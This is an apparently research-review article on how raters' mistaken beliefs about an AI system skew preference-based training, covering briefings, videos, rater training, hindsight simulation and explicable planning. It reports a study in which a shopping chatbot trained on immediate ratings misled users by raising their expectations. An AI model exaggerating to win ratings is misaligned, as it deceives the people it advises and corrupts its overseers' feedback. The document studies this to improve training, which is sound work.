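A developer who told both Ana and Ben that the robot never falls would not have to work out which of them was mistaken. If Ana believed it, she would value the short path at 10 and the long one at 8, and her chance of choosing the long path would drop from 73% to 12%. Ben already knew, so his chance would stay at 73%. Their choices would then differ because their values differ, and the algorithm could learn from both.

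Ana doesn't need to be fully convinced, but a small change is not enough. She prefers the short path only once she puts the chance of a fall below 20%. If the developer lowers her estimate from 30% to 25%, she still chooses the long path 62% of the time.

### Telling raters and showing them

Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about known limits before collecting preferences, such as gaps in the training data or a car's unusually limited turning radius. This takes little effort, but they warn that it works only if raters can understand the information, which may take technical expertise. For most people, "it can't make a U-turn on an ordinary street" would be more useful than a turning radius in metres.

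They also suggest collecting preferences in rounds and showing raters recordings of the system's current behaviour before each round. Developers who already train in rounds only have to run the current policy and record it. The main drawback is the time raters spend watching. At three to five seconds per comparison, a two-minute video takes as long as 24 to 40 comparisons.

Raters should ideally judge by the skill the system will have after training, but recordings show its current behaviour. An early recording may show a much clumsier system than the trained one and make raters too cautious. Later recordings can correct this only if the system still gets the practice it needs to improve.

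The driving study shows that a video can change what people prefer, and gives some evidence that the videos also changed what people believed. One video showed the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking a slower vehicle, while the other showed it drifting across lanes and crashing. Participants then wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 scored each answer for how safe it made the car sound. Answers written after the crash video scored lower.

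But the two videos gave opposite pictures of the car, so they could not both be accurate. The study tested whether a developer can change people's beliefs, not whether it can make them more accurate. Dandekar and colleagues leave training a system on real people's choices for future work because it would need many more preferences.

The only evidence on training comes from their simulated grid world, and it is mixed. When half of the agent's moves were subject to random noise, the agent scored an average of −7.36 if raters knew this and −8.45 if they assumed no noise. It scored −10.91 if they assumed a noise level of 0.1, even though that was closer to the truth. In that setting, a briefing that moved raters from assuming no noise to assuming 0.1 would have made the agent worse, while one that moved them to 0.3 would have raised the score slightly, to −8.18.

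### Changing the question or training the raters

Developers can also change how raters turn their values into choices. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' study. They wanted people to compare clips either by return (the total reward in the clip) or by regret (how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones).

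In the first study, participants saw each clip's return or regret on screen. They were not told to use the number, but their choices became more consistent with it. A real developer could not show these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the ratings are supposed to reveal.

In the second study, participants learned to calculate return or regret and practised with feedback. In a follow-up, participants learned the method in the delivery game and then applied it to a new spaceship game. The third study changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

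| Intervention | People per group | Choices closer to return | Choices closer to regret | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Better for both |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes | Worse for return, better for regret |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No | Better for both |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly | Better for both |

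The last column shows how often the learned reward function led to near-optimal behaviour. The researchers judged this from graphs and did not run a significance test. The smaller studies had nine or ten people per group, so a few unusual participants could also have had a large effect on the results.

Training takes effort. People taught to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating in the new game than those taught to calculate return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why the regret group's choices did not change. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where a path would leave them, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret instead.

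None of this corrects a false belief about a system. The researchers taught every participant the true rules of the game, so there was little to correct. If Ana learned to judge decisions by regret, she would still calculate regret using a 30% chance of falling. Asking about immediate outcomes might help her more if the clip showed a complete crossing, but it would do harm if the clip ended just before a crash.

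### Waiting for the consequences

Raters rely less on their beliefs about the future if they can see how things turned out. *RLHS* therefore shows raters simulated outcomes before they judge an AI adviser. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues argue that an adviser can raise its immediate ratings by making people expect too much. If a separate simulation supplies the outcome without using the adviser's claims, exaggeration no longer raises the ratings. This holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the adviser said.

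A large language model played the shopper and the judge and simulated the outcomes, producing 11,000 comparisons for each task, with no people taking part in the training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try two versions of a shopping chatbot, one trained on immediate judgements and one on judgements made after the simulated outcome.

Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants then decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

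| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

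The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot misled its users. The second ratings made the difference obvious. This is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know the result, but less direct evidence about training on human ratings, because both chatbots had learned from a simulated judge.

Hindsight corrects raters' beliefs about the results of what the AI actually did. In Gong and Zhang's robot vacuum example, the owner who thinks the robot cleans one room at a time will see by evening that the other rooms are still dirty, and can lower the rating. But the owner who marks the robot down for avoiding the living room will see a dirty living room, as expected, and learn nothing about hardwood.

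The shopping study had the same gap. People who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who wrongly turned down a suitable television never found out. To correct such beliefs, a developer would have to simulate what would have happened if the person or the system had acted differently. The simulation would need to be right about hardwood, because any error would mislead every rater in the same way. Liang and colleagues add that tasks with many stages may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

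### Explaining the difference, or acting as expected

The vacuum could also explain its behaviour, which researchers in robot planning call model reconciliation. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) defines this for a robot that plans with one model of the task and a person who interprets its behaviour with another. An explanation reduces the differences between the two models. Its success depends on how much the cost of the robot's plan differs from the cost of the plan the person expected, with both costs measured in the person's model. When the difference is zero, the robot's plan looks to the person like the best one available.

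Suppose a house has five rooms, each worth 10 points when clean. The owner thinks the vacuum can clean all five, so a run that skips the living room looks 10 points short of the expected 50. If the owner learns from the app that the vacuum gets stuck on the living room's hardwood floor, they will see that 40 points is the best it can do, and the gap disappears. An explanation about the battery would leave the gap at 10 points.

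To choose the right fact, the developer must have some idea of what the owner believes, so part of the problem of modelling beliefs remains. But a wrong guess does less harm here, because telling an owner something they already know wastes a few seconds, whereas an algorithm that corrects for a belief the owner never held will learn the wrong values.

Explicable planning does the opposite and changes the robot's behaviour to suit the person's expectations. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines an explicable plan as one that is about as good, in the person's model, as the best plan they can imagine. The plan must still work in reality, but *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) notes that it may not be the robot's best. The robot can learn roughly what people expect without knowing why they expect it. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance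 from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes asking people to score a robot's plans and fitting a formula to predict the scores.

To conform to the owner's expectations, the vacuum has to drive onto the hardwood. Suppose it tries the living room last, with a 30% chance of cleaning it and a 70% chance of getting stuck, which subtracts 15 points for the owner's trouble. It then averages 40 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 15 = 32.5 points per run, 7.5 fewer than the 40 it would get by staying off the hardwood.

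Planners often weigh the two aims in a single sum, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes. With points in place of costs, it would be:

score = points earned − weight × gap in the owner's eyes

Skipping the living room scores 40 − 10 × weight, and entering it scores 32.5. The vacuum will therefore drive onto the hardwood if the developer sets the weight above 0.75.

The loss also recurs with every run. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) compares such repeated losses with the one-time loss from changing the environment. The vacuum would lose 390 points over 52 weekly runs. If putting a gate across the living-room door meant a one-time loss of 100 points, the gate would make up for it within 14 runs, because the owner would no longer expect the vacuum to go in. An explanation would lose even fewer points, provided the owner believed it.

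Conforming to an observer's expectations does not always lower performance this much. In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang simulated an observer who wrongly thought that an agent slipped on ice and handled sand well. When sand would have trapped the agent, their method had it take the icy route despite the observer's expectations. When sand only slowed the agent, it took the sandy route and scored 92.4, compared with 93.3 for an agent that ignored expectations.

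They also tested the method with people, using a simulation in which a driver on a sleety road had to react when the vehicle in front slowed suddenly. Of 14 participants, 12 expected the brakes to work well. Eleven new participants then rated three responses from 1 to 10. Changing lanes at once was the most effective on the slippery road but averaged 5.0. Braking without changing lanes, which brought the car dangerously close to the one in front, averaged 5.9. The new method's response, braking first and then changing lanes, averaged 7.6.

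The sample is too small to establish that people preferred braking to changing lanes, but the ratings are consistent with the false belief about brakes. The compromise pleased people without correcting that belief, and a car that starts by braking may strengthen it. If developers trained the car on such ratings, they could teach it to brake on sleet. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that when a system overrides people's preferences, it should explain why.

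### When the evidence doesn't reach raters, or doesn't persuade them

Some planning methods, such as the one in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), assume that people revise their expectations as they watch a robot act. Shaheen and colleagues, who ran the cliff-walking trial, doubt that watching is enough. A cautious person may stop the robot from ever trying the action that would prove them wrong. If Ana's ratings keep the robot on the long path, she will never see it walk safely along the edge. A developer could address this by showing her recordings of it doing so on a test course.

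Even then, she might need to see several safe crossings. Suppose a rater like Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot falls on 30% of crossings, and a 10% chance that it never falls. If she weighs the evidence correctly, five safe crossings will lower her estimate of the risk of a fall from 27% to 18%, enough to make her prefer the short path. She will need nine if she gives each crossing half its proper weight. Shaheen and colleagues point to research on risk showing that beliefs often resist contrary evidence, and suggest that people may attribute an unexpected success to something else.

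Teaching people how a robot behaves is difficult even when they have no strong beliefs to give up. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) showed 39 people how two simulated robots moved around a grid and tested whether they could predict new routes. Some participants also had to explain their predictions, and others had to correct a wrong route based on a common mistake. Neither exercise significantly improved their predictions, immediately or about a day later. With 12 to 14 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

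In pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that people often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Asking raters whether a briefing helped is therefore a poor way to evaluate it. It is better to have them predict what the system will do next and compare their predictions with what it does.

A few examples can also mislead raters when a system's abilities are uneven. Suppose a coding assistant does well on 95% of requests but almost always fails on the other 5%, which involve time zones. There is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen requests will include none about time zones. Raters who see ten successes may conclude that the assistant can handle anything, the kind of generalisation that Vafa and colleagues observed. The developer could show raters a time-zone failure separately and tell them that such requests make up 5% of the total.

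Briefings also go out of date. Suppose raters read that a chatbot can't search the web, and a month later its developers add a search tool. Raters who remember the briefing will mistake a genuine search for an invented one and mark it down, which will train the chatbot not to use the tool. A more convincing briefing will do more damage. Showing raters fresh examples before each round reduces this problem, but ratings from earlier rounds may still be in the training data. Developers would need to record which version of the system each rater had read about.

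### Informing raters or steering them

A developer who shows raters examples of a system's behaviour can correct their beliefs about it or distort them. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the examples represent what the system really does. Showing raters unfiltered recordings of its current behaviour informs them, while showing them a selection that hides its failures manipulates them and makes their feedback less reliable.

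The examples alone may not show whether someone has removed the failures. If a robot fails one run in five, a random sample of five runs has a 33% chance of containing no failures, and would then look just like a sample with the failures removed. The developer can make the difference visible by choosing the sampling rule before running the robot and publishing that rule with the recordings.

Selecting examples can also be honest. Narayan's participants saw examples chosen to address common misconceptions, and these may teach people more than a random sample would. Such examples could still give raters a false idea of how often a problem occurs, so raters need to know how the developer chose them. Alarming wording, as in the cliff-walking trial, may also steer raters.

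Comparing raters' predictions with the system's record is a fairer test of a briefing than checking whether ratings rise or raters agree more, because a misleading briefing can achieve both. If a car crashes on 2% of drives, a good briefing should bring raters' estimates closer to 2%, even though raters who had expected no crashes will then rate the car lower.
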